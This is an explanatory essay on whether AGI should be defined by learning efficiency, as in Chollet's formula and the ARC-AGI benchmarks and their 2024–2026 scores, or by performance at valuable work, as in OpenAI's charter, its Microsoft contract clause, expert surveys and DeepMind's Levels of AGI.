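# AGI as efficient learning or as doing the work: which conception matters for judging impact and risk

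## What are the two conceptions of AGI, and how can they disagree about the same system?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or surpass people across most kinds of mental work, whereas a chess program or a spam filter handles only one. Most people who use the term would accept this description, but they disagree about what would count as having built AGI. The answer matters now that several of the largest AI companies say AGI is their goal.

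There are two broad, competing conceptions of AGI. The performance conception defines AGI by how well a system performs and across how many tasks, regardless of how it acquired the ability. OpenAI's charter, whose standard is "most economically valuable work", and Levels of AGI, a scale from researchers at Google DeepMind, both fit this conception. The efficiency conception defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. *ARC-AGI Series*, an explanatory page from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs a family of puzzle tests for AI, accordingly defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

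### Skill and what it costs

Suppose two people can converse in Portuguese equally well and therefore have the same skill. One grew up speaking Spanish and the other knew no related language, so they had different priors, meaning the knowledge a learner has before starting a task. Both then took forty lessons, and what they learned about Portuguese there is their experience. Most of us would call the one who knew no related language the better learner, although the two would score the same on a test of spoken Portuguese.

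Following Raymond Cattell, psychologists also distinguish crystallized skill from fluid intelligence. Crystallized skill is ability you have already learned, such as reading or conversational Portuguese. Fluid intelligence is the ability to handle a problem for which you have no learned solution, such as working out an unfamiliar board game from its rule sheet.

François Chollet built his version of the efficiency conception from these pieces in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected that AI developers can "buy" skill for a machine, either by writing the knowledge in by hand, as the engineers of IBM's Deep Blue did for chess, or by adding training data. He illustrated the second method with a thought experiment about a lookup table that pairs situations in a video game with the right move for each. In a new situation, the program finds the nearest entry and plays its move. With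 enough entries, the program will play as well as anyone could wish. But adding entries does not improve its ability to handle situations unlike those in the table, because that depends on how the program judges nearness, which has not changed.

People rarely distinguish skill from learning ability because in humans the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can safely infer that anyone who plays it well has a general capacity to learn. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill another way.

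He limited this complaint, writing that performance on a task is "a perfectly appropriate and effective measure of success" when the whole aim is to handle that task as specified. Someone who wants a machine only to play chess has no reason to care how it learned. An employer who wants to automate a clerk's job may or may not be in the same position, depending on how often the job involves something nobody specified.

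### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a warning about arms races. He feared that arms production "fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence" would push evenly matched rivals towards striking first, and he expected wage labour to lose its place as an organizing principle of the world economy. His definition included elements of both conceptions, since it described systems that could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could also replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. His forecasts rested almost entirely on the systems' ability to replace people in those operations.

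The phrase spread through Ben Goertzel rather than Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, the general factor in psychology that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he thought "general" was a problem because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, when someone pointed it out to him.

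The disagreement is much older than the term AGI. Chollet traces it to two founders of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined the field as the science of getting machines to perform tasks that take intelligence when people do them. Chollet contrasts this with another scholar's paraphrase of John McCarthy, which defines AI in terms of machines doing tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he later compared skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to places that have none.

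The history is less tidy than the slogans suggest. Chollet admits that McCarthy himself believed the way to generality was better knowledge bases, which means more priors. Chollet's later account also ties Minsky's side to economic impact, which the 1968 wording doesn't mention. Many tasks require intelligence in people but nobody pays for them, so the economic-work definition is a narrower, later kind of performance definition.

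### AlphaGo Zero, by the numbers

The board game Go is a good test case because we know roughly how many games each side played. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without any human games.

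AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. Before each move, a search procedure simulated 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds and chose the most promising. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights, was then trained to predict which moves the search would favour and who would win. A better network made the next round of searching stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was outplaying the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second, larger run lasted about 40 days and took 29 million games.

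Lee has probably played around 50,000 games in his life, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), a critique of AI from cognitive science. So the short run used about 98 times as many games as he has played, and the long run about 580 times as many. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million.

AlphaGo Zero is superhuman at Go but looks poor when judged by the skill it gained per game. It also learned ladders, a type of long capturing sequence, only late in training, whereas human beginners meet them early on.

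AlphaGo Zero's low mark for efficiency depends on the comparison, because it learned efficiently for a machine. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* puts its predecessor's training at 30 million games over several months, and quotes David Silver, who led the work, saying that "algorithms matter much more" than people assume. The cognitive scientists put the predecessor's total at 100 million games or more, because DeepMind retrained it several times on 30 million games each. Learning efficiency comes in degrees, and engineers can raise it.

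Priors complicate the score for both AlphaGo Zero and Lee. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fair contests between people and game programs, objects that engineers supplied the rules of Go and the method of tree search, which the system could not have learned but a person can. Lee did not start from nothing either. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that human masters grow up with stronger players to learn from and a vast store of recorded games, and that even the most gifted person, reinventing the game alone, would not beat a first-dan professional.

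*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* considers a general form of the same objection, that the comparison leaves out the immense amount of training people get from evolution and childhood. It grants that people start with a large advantage and replies that this advantage is exactly what machines lack. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to build better learners, but it doesn't settle how efficiently people learn compared with machines, since nobody knows how many games of Go would be equivalent to what a person gets from their culture.

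Yudkowsky was also looking at how long the program took to learn, and the number of games hardly mattered to him. His dispute with Chollet was over whether a machine's abilities could race past ours, so he cared that the program had gone from scratch to far above human level in three days. The number of games helps you judge how well a program learns, but you need the elapsed time to judge how soon it will beat you.

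### Broad and narrow, efficient and inefficient

AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how its makers soon applied a more general form of the algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), so the training method worked for other games even though the trained system could not play them. But in 2019 Chollet knew of no application for the method outside board games. Breadth of skill therefore has to be a separate axis from learning efficiency, which gives four combinations.

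| | Efficient learning | Inefficient learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad skill** | People | Large language models |
| **Narrow skill** | Bayesian Program Learning, on handwritten characters | AlphaGo Zero, on Go |

Systems that learn efficiently but only in a narrow domain are the least familiar case. Bayesian Program Learning, a 2015 system, represents a written character as a program for drawing it, built from reusable strokes. After seeing one example of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet, it can identify other examples about as well as a person can. By comparison, a standard dataset of handwritten digits has 6,000 examples of each digit. But the system only handles handwriting, so no one would expect it to do a person's job.

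Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, go in the broad but inefficient cell because they acquire their range from more text than any person could read. The two conceptions therefore disagree about whether these models are AGI. George Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived when machines "started to have language", because a model that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of requests, including ones it never trained for. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire Internet, and would reason better than we do after reading far less. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every fact about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is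 AGI.

The table does not show how skilled a system is. In Musser's examples, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate. An early language model might therefore fall in the same cell as a far stronger successor, even though only the successor would concern an employer.

A broad system that learned inefficiently might also be weaker than its test scores suggest. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players in a version of the game limited to 16 of its more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet saw this as typical of skill gained through large amounts of training data. He also doubted that anyone could gather enough data for the most valuable real-world uses, citing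 a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a car to drive by plain imitation. AlphaGo Zero never faced this kind of test because the rules of Go don't change. In Chollet's 2019 view, it would be very hard to build a dependable system that was broad but learned inefficiently.

Language models have since gained more skill through inefficient learning than he expected from the methods of the day, and ARC Prize now grants that AI "can automate many valuable tasks". It still reserves open-ended innovation and discovery for people, and it calls automating most paid work a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. These claims don't settle whether a system that needs thousands of times more practice than a person, but ends up able to do most of what people do, could take over most jobs or most research, or cause a catastrophe.

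## How does the efficiency conception define and measure intelligence?

An ordinary test measures how well a system performs, but not how efficiently it learned. In 2019 Chollet proposed a formula that weighs a system's skill against its priors and experience. He also introduced ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that put the same idea into practice. Nobody can compute the formula exactly, so researchers have mostly relied on the puzzles since then.

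### What a fair test has to control for

Psychologists give people unfamiliar IQ problems and assume that nobody has practised for them, but that assumption fails for machines. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests, but its developer had worked out the abstract form of the problem and written the solution into the code. In Chollet's view, the developer had passed the test, and the program deserved no more credit than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

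Training data can also produce skill, as with the lookup table in his video-game example. He concluded that a fair measure must account for priors, experience, and generalization difficulty, his term for how much the test differs from the practice. This difference matters because a system can pass from memory if the test repeats the practice.

### The formula, term by term

Chollet attributes intelligence to the learner and skill to the program it produces. A task, such as chess, presents situations and scores the responses. The learner, which he calls the "intelligent system", practises the task and then produces a fixed "skill program" to handle it. When engineers train a neural network on a game, the training procedure is the learner and the finished network is the skill program.

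Chollet measures the rest in units of information. The algorithmic complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. That program may be shorter if it can consult other data, and the difference in length measures how much the other data reveals about the first. The solution to a task is the shortest program that performs it to a chosen standard. Chollet expresses three quantities as fractions of the solution's length.

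Priors (P) are the share of the solution that the learner's starting state already supplies. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly counts toward P.

Experience (E) is the total relevant information, summed over every step of practice, that the learner is offered and does not yet have. Noise and repetition of what the learner already knows don't count. But a slow learner may need to see the same information many times before learning it, and each of those exposures adds to the total.

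Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution still missing once you have the learner's starting state and the shortest program that handles the practice perfectly. It is zero when the simplest rule that fits the practice also passes the test. Chollet at one point describes GD as the share that the starting state and program explain, but in his equation and his comments on it, GD is the unexplained share.

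The formula then reads:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

θ is the required level of skill, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. The sum covers the courses of practice that get the learner to that level, each weighted by its probability p, so a learner that gets there only half the time scores lower. The average covers a chosen scope of tasks. Chollet chooses the tasks that matter to people, and he admits that preferring one scope to another is subjective.

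Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the shortest program for playing a new card game well is 1,000 bits long, and that ω, θ and p are each 1. Three systems end up playing equally well.

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 |
| Coached system | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.05 |

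The quick and slow learners start with the same 100 bits of useful knowledge and play the same practice games, which contain 400 bits of new information. The quick learner absorbs all of it in one pass. The slow one absorbs a sixth of what it still lacks on each pass, so it has been offered about 2,400 bits by the end of practice and scores a fifth as much as the quick learner. The coached system hardly practised, because its developers had built in 900 bits of the solution. Its score is lower both because its priors are large and because they leave very little for it to work out.

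The example of the coached system also applies to systems with a lot of stored skill. Chollet notes that a learner that can already do a task when it starts will score poorly on it, since nothing remains to generalize. So a system that stored broad skill during its development would score lowest on the tasks it does best. That development could be counted as experience rather than as priors, but it would still go in the denominator.

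### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information. Chollet lists other things it could have included: the computing power needed to train the system and to run the finished program, learning time, energy use, and the risk of practising when mistakes are dangerous. He expected other researchers to include them in definitions for particular uses. He also thought that information efficiency often tracks energy use and risk, since a learner that needs fewer attempts usually uses less energy and does less damage.

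These omissions matter a great deal for judging impact. A company deciding whether to replace a team with software will ask what each task costs to run and how soon the software will be ready, and the formula includes neither. The slow learner in the example might master the card game overnight on cheap hardware while the quick learner takes a year, and their scores would stay the same. An efficient learner could also be too expensive for anyone to use.

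The formula has drawn objections even as a measure of learning. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that algorithmic complexity cannot be computed, even to within a fixed margin of error. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. A task with a generalization difficulty of 1/100 in one language would score 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, almost the maximum of 1, in another language where every program needs a million extra bits. Gurevich still likes the idea of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition, but thinks the mathematics serves better as inspiration than as a foundation. He also put the matter to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked which real-world phenomenon Chollet's model captures.

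Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn better than adults, so under this definition a person's intelligence would decline as they grow up. Chen adds that learning curves can cross. One student may quickly reach 90% mastery and then stall, while another starts slowly and overtakes. Chollet addresses the crossing curves by comparing learners only at a fixed level of skill, but the winner may then depend on the level chosen. His answer to the objection about children is weaker. However, he never claimed to have found the one true definition, and wanted one that would point researchers towards flexible machines.

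### How the formula became a test

Like Chollet, ARC Prize rejects the economic-work definition of AGI because developers can buy the skills on any list of jobs. It adds that a system must be able to acquire skills and abstractions before it can speed up innovation. By March 2026, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of its benchmark, ARC Prize was defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

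The puzzles are meant to control for the terms of the formula that are hard to compute. To control for priors, they rely only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people have at birth or pick up soon after. This includes knowing that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as basic counting and geometry. No puzzle needs language. To control for experience, every test-taker gets the same few examples. To control for generalization difficulty, the puzzles used for scoring are new to the system and its developers.

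Each task in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. In one task, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle in each "after" grid. The test-taker isn't told the rule and must draw the "after" for a new "before" grid, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet wrote 1,000 tasks and kept 200 private.

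ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. A solver has to combine several steps, apply rules in sequence, or work out what a symbol stands for. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on an average task from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can use at most a handful of keys, an undo button and a click. There are no instructions, so the player must act to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the formula because it counts moves, and Chollet suggested in 2019 that a better test would count how much feedback a learner needs.

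### Counting moves

The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI took (a) with a human baseline (h), and squares the ratio:

Level score = (h ÷ a)²

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to system actions so that inefficient solutions earn little. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* says that a system that beats the human can score at most 115% on a level, but the formula it prints squares the cap too, which would allow 132%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the fifth carries 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system finished.

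Suppose a system clears the first three levels of such a game with twice as many actions as a human, then gets stuck. Those levels carry 6/15 of the weight and earn 25% each, so the system scores 10% on the game. ARC Prize also stops a run when the system has used five times the median human number of actions on a level, partly because a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so between moves a system can reason for any length of time and call tools without lowering its score. ARC Prize presents the action count as a stand-in for data, time, compute and risk. That is doubtful for time and compute, since a system could use large amounts of both on each move and still get full marks.

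A typical person would score below 100%, even though ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level comes from around the middle of only those people who completed it.

### The scores, from 2024 to July 2026

In ARC-AGI-1's first five years, training larger models on more data barely raised scores, though it was improving AI everywhere else. GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model, reached about 10%, while people score above 95%, according to Chollet's figures reported by The Decoder. Scores rose when systems began to adapt during the test itself. Some entrants in the 2024 competition adjusted their model on each puzzle's own examples. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, worked through intermediate steps before answering, and a specialized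 version matched people on ARC-AGI-1. It scored only 1–2% on ARC-AGI-2.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Competition entry that trained during the test | 53.5% | | |
| 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | | 24% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.50% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | | | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |

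The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose about sixtyfold in four months. The June figure comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and the July figures from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and that the model translated some games into algebra, which testers hadn't seen a model do before. By then, models had still beaten only six of the 25 public games.

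The scores also depend on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers during the test. ARC Prize's official runs use a single short prompt and no special tools. *ARC-AGI-3* justifies this with an experiment in which a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that the people who built the harness had supplied much of the intelligence.

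That argument works less well against general settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two such settings. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning available, much as a person playing the game would remember why they made their last move. The other condenses old material when the model's memory fills up. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

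### How Chollet reads the gains

Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize accept that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence. In *ARC-AGI-3* they say the first two benchmarks detected its arrival, and they expect agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. But they think this ability is narrow. Reasoning models do well, they say, where they have enough knowledge of the field and where answers can be checked exactly, as computer code can be with tests. They argue that people can reason about a subject even when they know little about it.

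They also think that the high scores on the older puzzles overstate the models' ability. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After enough of this, the real test contains little that is new to the model. They cite Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given a prompt that contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI. Its reasoning still referred to the colours ARC uses for those numbers, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC data in training. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, and the evidence doesn't show how much of the model's score came from having seen ARC data.

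In 2019 Chollet predicted that a machine that solved ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called the prediction highly speculative and said that unintelligent shortcuts might prove it wrong. Opus 5 has since scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so either current models have much of the ability he described or the test had the kind of weakness he feared. ARC Prize's position combines the two explanations and holds that the gap between people and machines keeps changing, so new tests are needed. A critic could object that this changes the standard after models have met it. The defence is that every version tests the ability to handle something new, and a puzzle stops being new once developers can train on millions like it.

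The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to attribute to memorization, because ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. Developers could still train on generated games in the same style, as ARC Prize warned at launch, and a score alone doesn't show whether anyone has.

### Measuring speed instead

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping Chollet's emphasis on learning but dropping the word "general". It defines Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. It measures this by how fast a system acquires new skills. The paper argues that definitions based on performance need an ever-growing list of tests, whereas a definition based on learning specifies what to measure.

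Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Chollet's use of people as the yardstick. Magnus Carlsen is by many accounts the best chess player in history, yet ordinary computers beat him easily. They conclude that people are bad at chess and don't notice. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has replied that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Chollet agrees with them that human intelligence is specialized. He notes that people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points but do worse than a crude rule of thumb at finding the longest one. He uses people as the yardstick because human tasks are the only ones we know how to assess.

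Measuring learning by speed could change how real systems rank. AlphaGo Zero needed a great many games to learn, but it learned very quickly by the clock. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "utility", though, and without a definition you can't say which skills to time. Chollet's formula has the same problem, which he handles by letting the evaluator choose a value.

### Is it only a test of puzzles?

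All three versions of ARC-AGI use abstract shapes on coloured grids, so scores might reveal little about anything else. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet established the test's validity, meaning how well scores predict performance on other activities, and he proposed large studies to find out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* defends the games as a "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also involve. This is a sensible reason to design the games that way, but it doesn't replace the studies Chollet proposed. Jobs also require things the games deliberately exclude, such as knowledge of the field and the ability to use language.

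OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 because, it says, the same model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The two settings explain part of the gap, but anyone who had judged the model by its official ARC-AGI-3 score would have badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

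## How do performance definitions work, from OpenAI's charter to Levels of AGI?

Performance definitions of AGI judge a system by whether it can do most of what people can do, regardless of how much practice it needed. For example, the simplest way to find out whether GPT-5.6 Sol can do mathematics is to give it mathematics problems. Anyone who writes such a definition must decide which tasks count, how well a system must do them and which people it must beat. These choices can move the date of AGI's arrival by decades, and part of a commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on them for several years.

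### OpenAI's charter, phrase by phrase

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition mattered in practice because OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which nobody can estimate without knowing what would count as success.

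"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that works well only while a person directs each step. It can't rule out all supervision, since most employees have managers, and OpenAI didn't specify how much direction is too much. Suppose a program drafts a sound contract whenever a lawyer describes the deal. A junior lawyer does the same, so you could call the program a replacement for the junior lawyer or a very good tool for the senior one.

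The plural "systems" in OpenAI's definition leaves another gap, because thousands of specialized programs might together outperform people at most paid work even if each could do only one job, such as bookkeeping or reading X-rays. They could change the economy as much as a single general system would. The word "general" in AGI suggests that OpenAI meant something broader than a collection of single-job programs, but its definition doesn't require that.

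"Outperform humans" might mean beating the average bookkeeper or the best one, and it leaves out cost. A system that keeps slightly better books than a person but costs ten times the salary would outperform the bookkeeper without threatening anyone's job.

Whether a system can do "most" work depends on how you count work. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 45 do desk work for $60,000 a year and 55 do physical work for $30,000. A system that outperforms all the desk workers but none of the physical workers can do 45% of the jobs, so it falls short of AGI if you count jobs. It qualifies if you count wages, because desk workers earn $2.7 million of the $4.35 million total, or 62%. If you exclude physical work, the system can do 100% of the work.

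OpenAI's charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts toward AGI. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the Levels of AGI scale, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) took OpenAI's closure of its robotics research division in 2021 as a sign that it didn't mean to require robots. This evidence is indirect, since a company can drop a line of research for many reasons.

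The list of jobs also changes over time. Most people worked the land in 1800, so farm machinery would have gone a long way towards meeting a threshold based on the jobs of that time, though nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. If the threshold is based on current jobs instead, it gets harder to reach as machines improve. When a machine takes over a task, the price of the task usually falls and people move to work the machine can't do. Paid human work therefore consists more and more of tasks where people have an edge over machines.

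### What the agreement with Microsoft required

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing in it. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. The software developer Simon Willison collected the arrangement's public wording from the seven years that followed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

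The companies kept the contract private, but in December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to these documents, the companies' 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* instead describes the definition in that report as close to the charter's, with the profit requirement added. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

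The profit trigger makes sense as a contract term. OpenAI had capped what early investors could earn, and the clause protected Microsoft's rights until OpenAI had the means to pay them in full. But profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do. If two companies had identical systems, the one with a monopoly could reach $100 billion in profit while the one with ten rivals never would.

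The companies changed the process in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Several rights depended on the answer:

| Right | When it ended under the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure's exclusive right to host its API (the interface developers use) | At AGI |
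| OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | In 2032, with models built after AGI included |

The announcement didn't set out the criteria the panel would apply. Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement in February that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged.

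Two months later they removed the trigger. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The statement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it had been removed.

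The episode is good evidence that the charter's definition is hard to enforce, but weaker evidence that it is meaningless. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so any vagueness in the definition was going to cause trouble. A date is also easier to agree on than almost any fact about technology.

OpenAI's use of the term has also loosened. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a target of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would define what that meant when the time came. According to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles Altman published in 2026 focus more on AI's present effects than the charter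 did. OpenAI's *Our principles* still refers to "other AGI efforts" and says the company expects to work with them on serious safety problems before going further.

### The definitions behind expert forecasts

Surveys that ask experts when AGI will arrive have to fill the same gaps, and some do so more carefully. In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They used two other definitions instead of the term AGI.

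The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as existing when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions include cost, which the charter omits. Both concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone has deployed them. For high-level machine intelligence, respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

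"Every" is a far stricter standard than the charter's "most". A machine that could do all paid work except plumbing might qualify as AGI under the charter but would meet neither survey definition. A person's forecast for high-level machine intelligence should therefore be later than their forecast for the charter's AGI, unless they expect machines to master the last few tasks quickly.

The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. The researchers can't have held a consistent view of both, because the two survey definitions look almost equivalent: an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. The dates are several years old and matter less here than the 69-year gap between them. That gap came almost entirely from asking about tasks in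 the first case and occupations in the second.

### The grid in Levels of AGI

Survey definitions set a single threshold for AGI, while the Levels of AGI scale has several. Meredith Ringel Morris wrote it with seven colleagues at DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. They compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them.

For the dispute with Chollet, the most important principle in "Levels of AGI" is to judge capabilities, not processes. To count as AGI, a system doesn't have to think, understand or learn the way people do, or be conscious. Morris and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, succeed without human-like learning. They also praise OpenAI's charter for defining AGI by performance and leaving the mechanism open.

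"Levels of AGI" also requires both generality and performance, so it disagrees with Agüera y Arcas that language models already qualified as AGI in 2023. A model that can discuss anything but often gets its sums wrong is general but doesn't perform well enough. The tasks should be cognitive, with physical skill optional, and should be ones people value in real life, including artistic and social tasks, even if these are harder to score than a multiple-choice test.

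Another principle is to judge a system's potential, not its deployment. A system that could replace a workforce is AGI even if the law forbids anyone to use it. The scale therefore differs from any trigger based on profits, which a company can earn only by selling something. Finally, "Levels of AGI" calls for stages, like those engineers use for self-driving cars, so that people can discuss the risks of each stage before the last one arrives.

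The resulting grid has performance on one axis and generality on the other. Percentiles are measured against adults who have the relevant skill, so the scale compares a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | | Calculator software | Crowds of human workers hired online |
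| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

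To get a general rating, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI overall. They recommended that developers publish each model's full mixture of levels. A single rating would hide, for instance, that a system had learned a lot of chemical engineering before it had learned much ethical reasoning, an order they thought could be dangerous.

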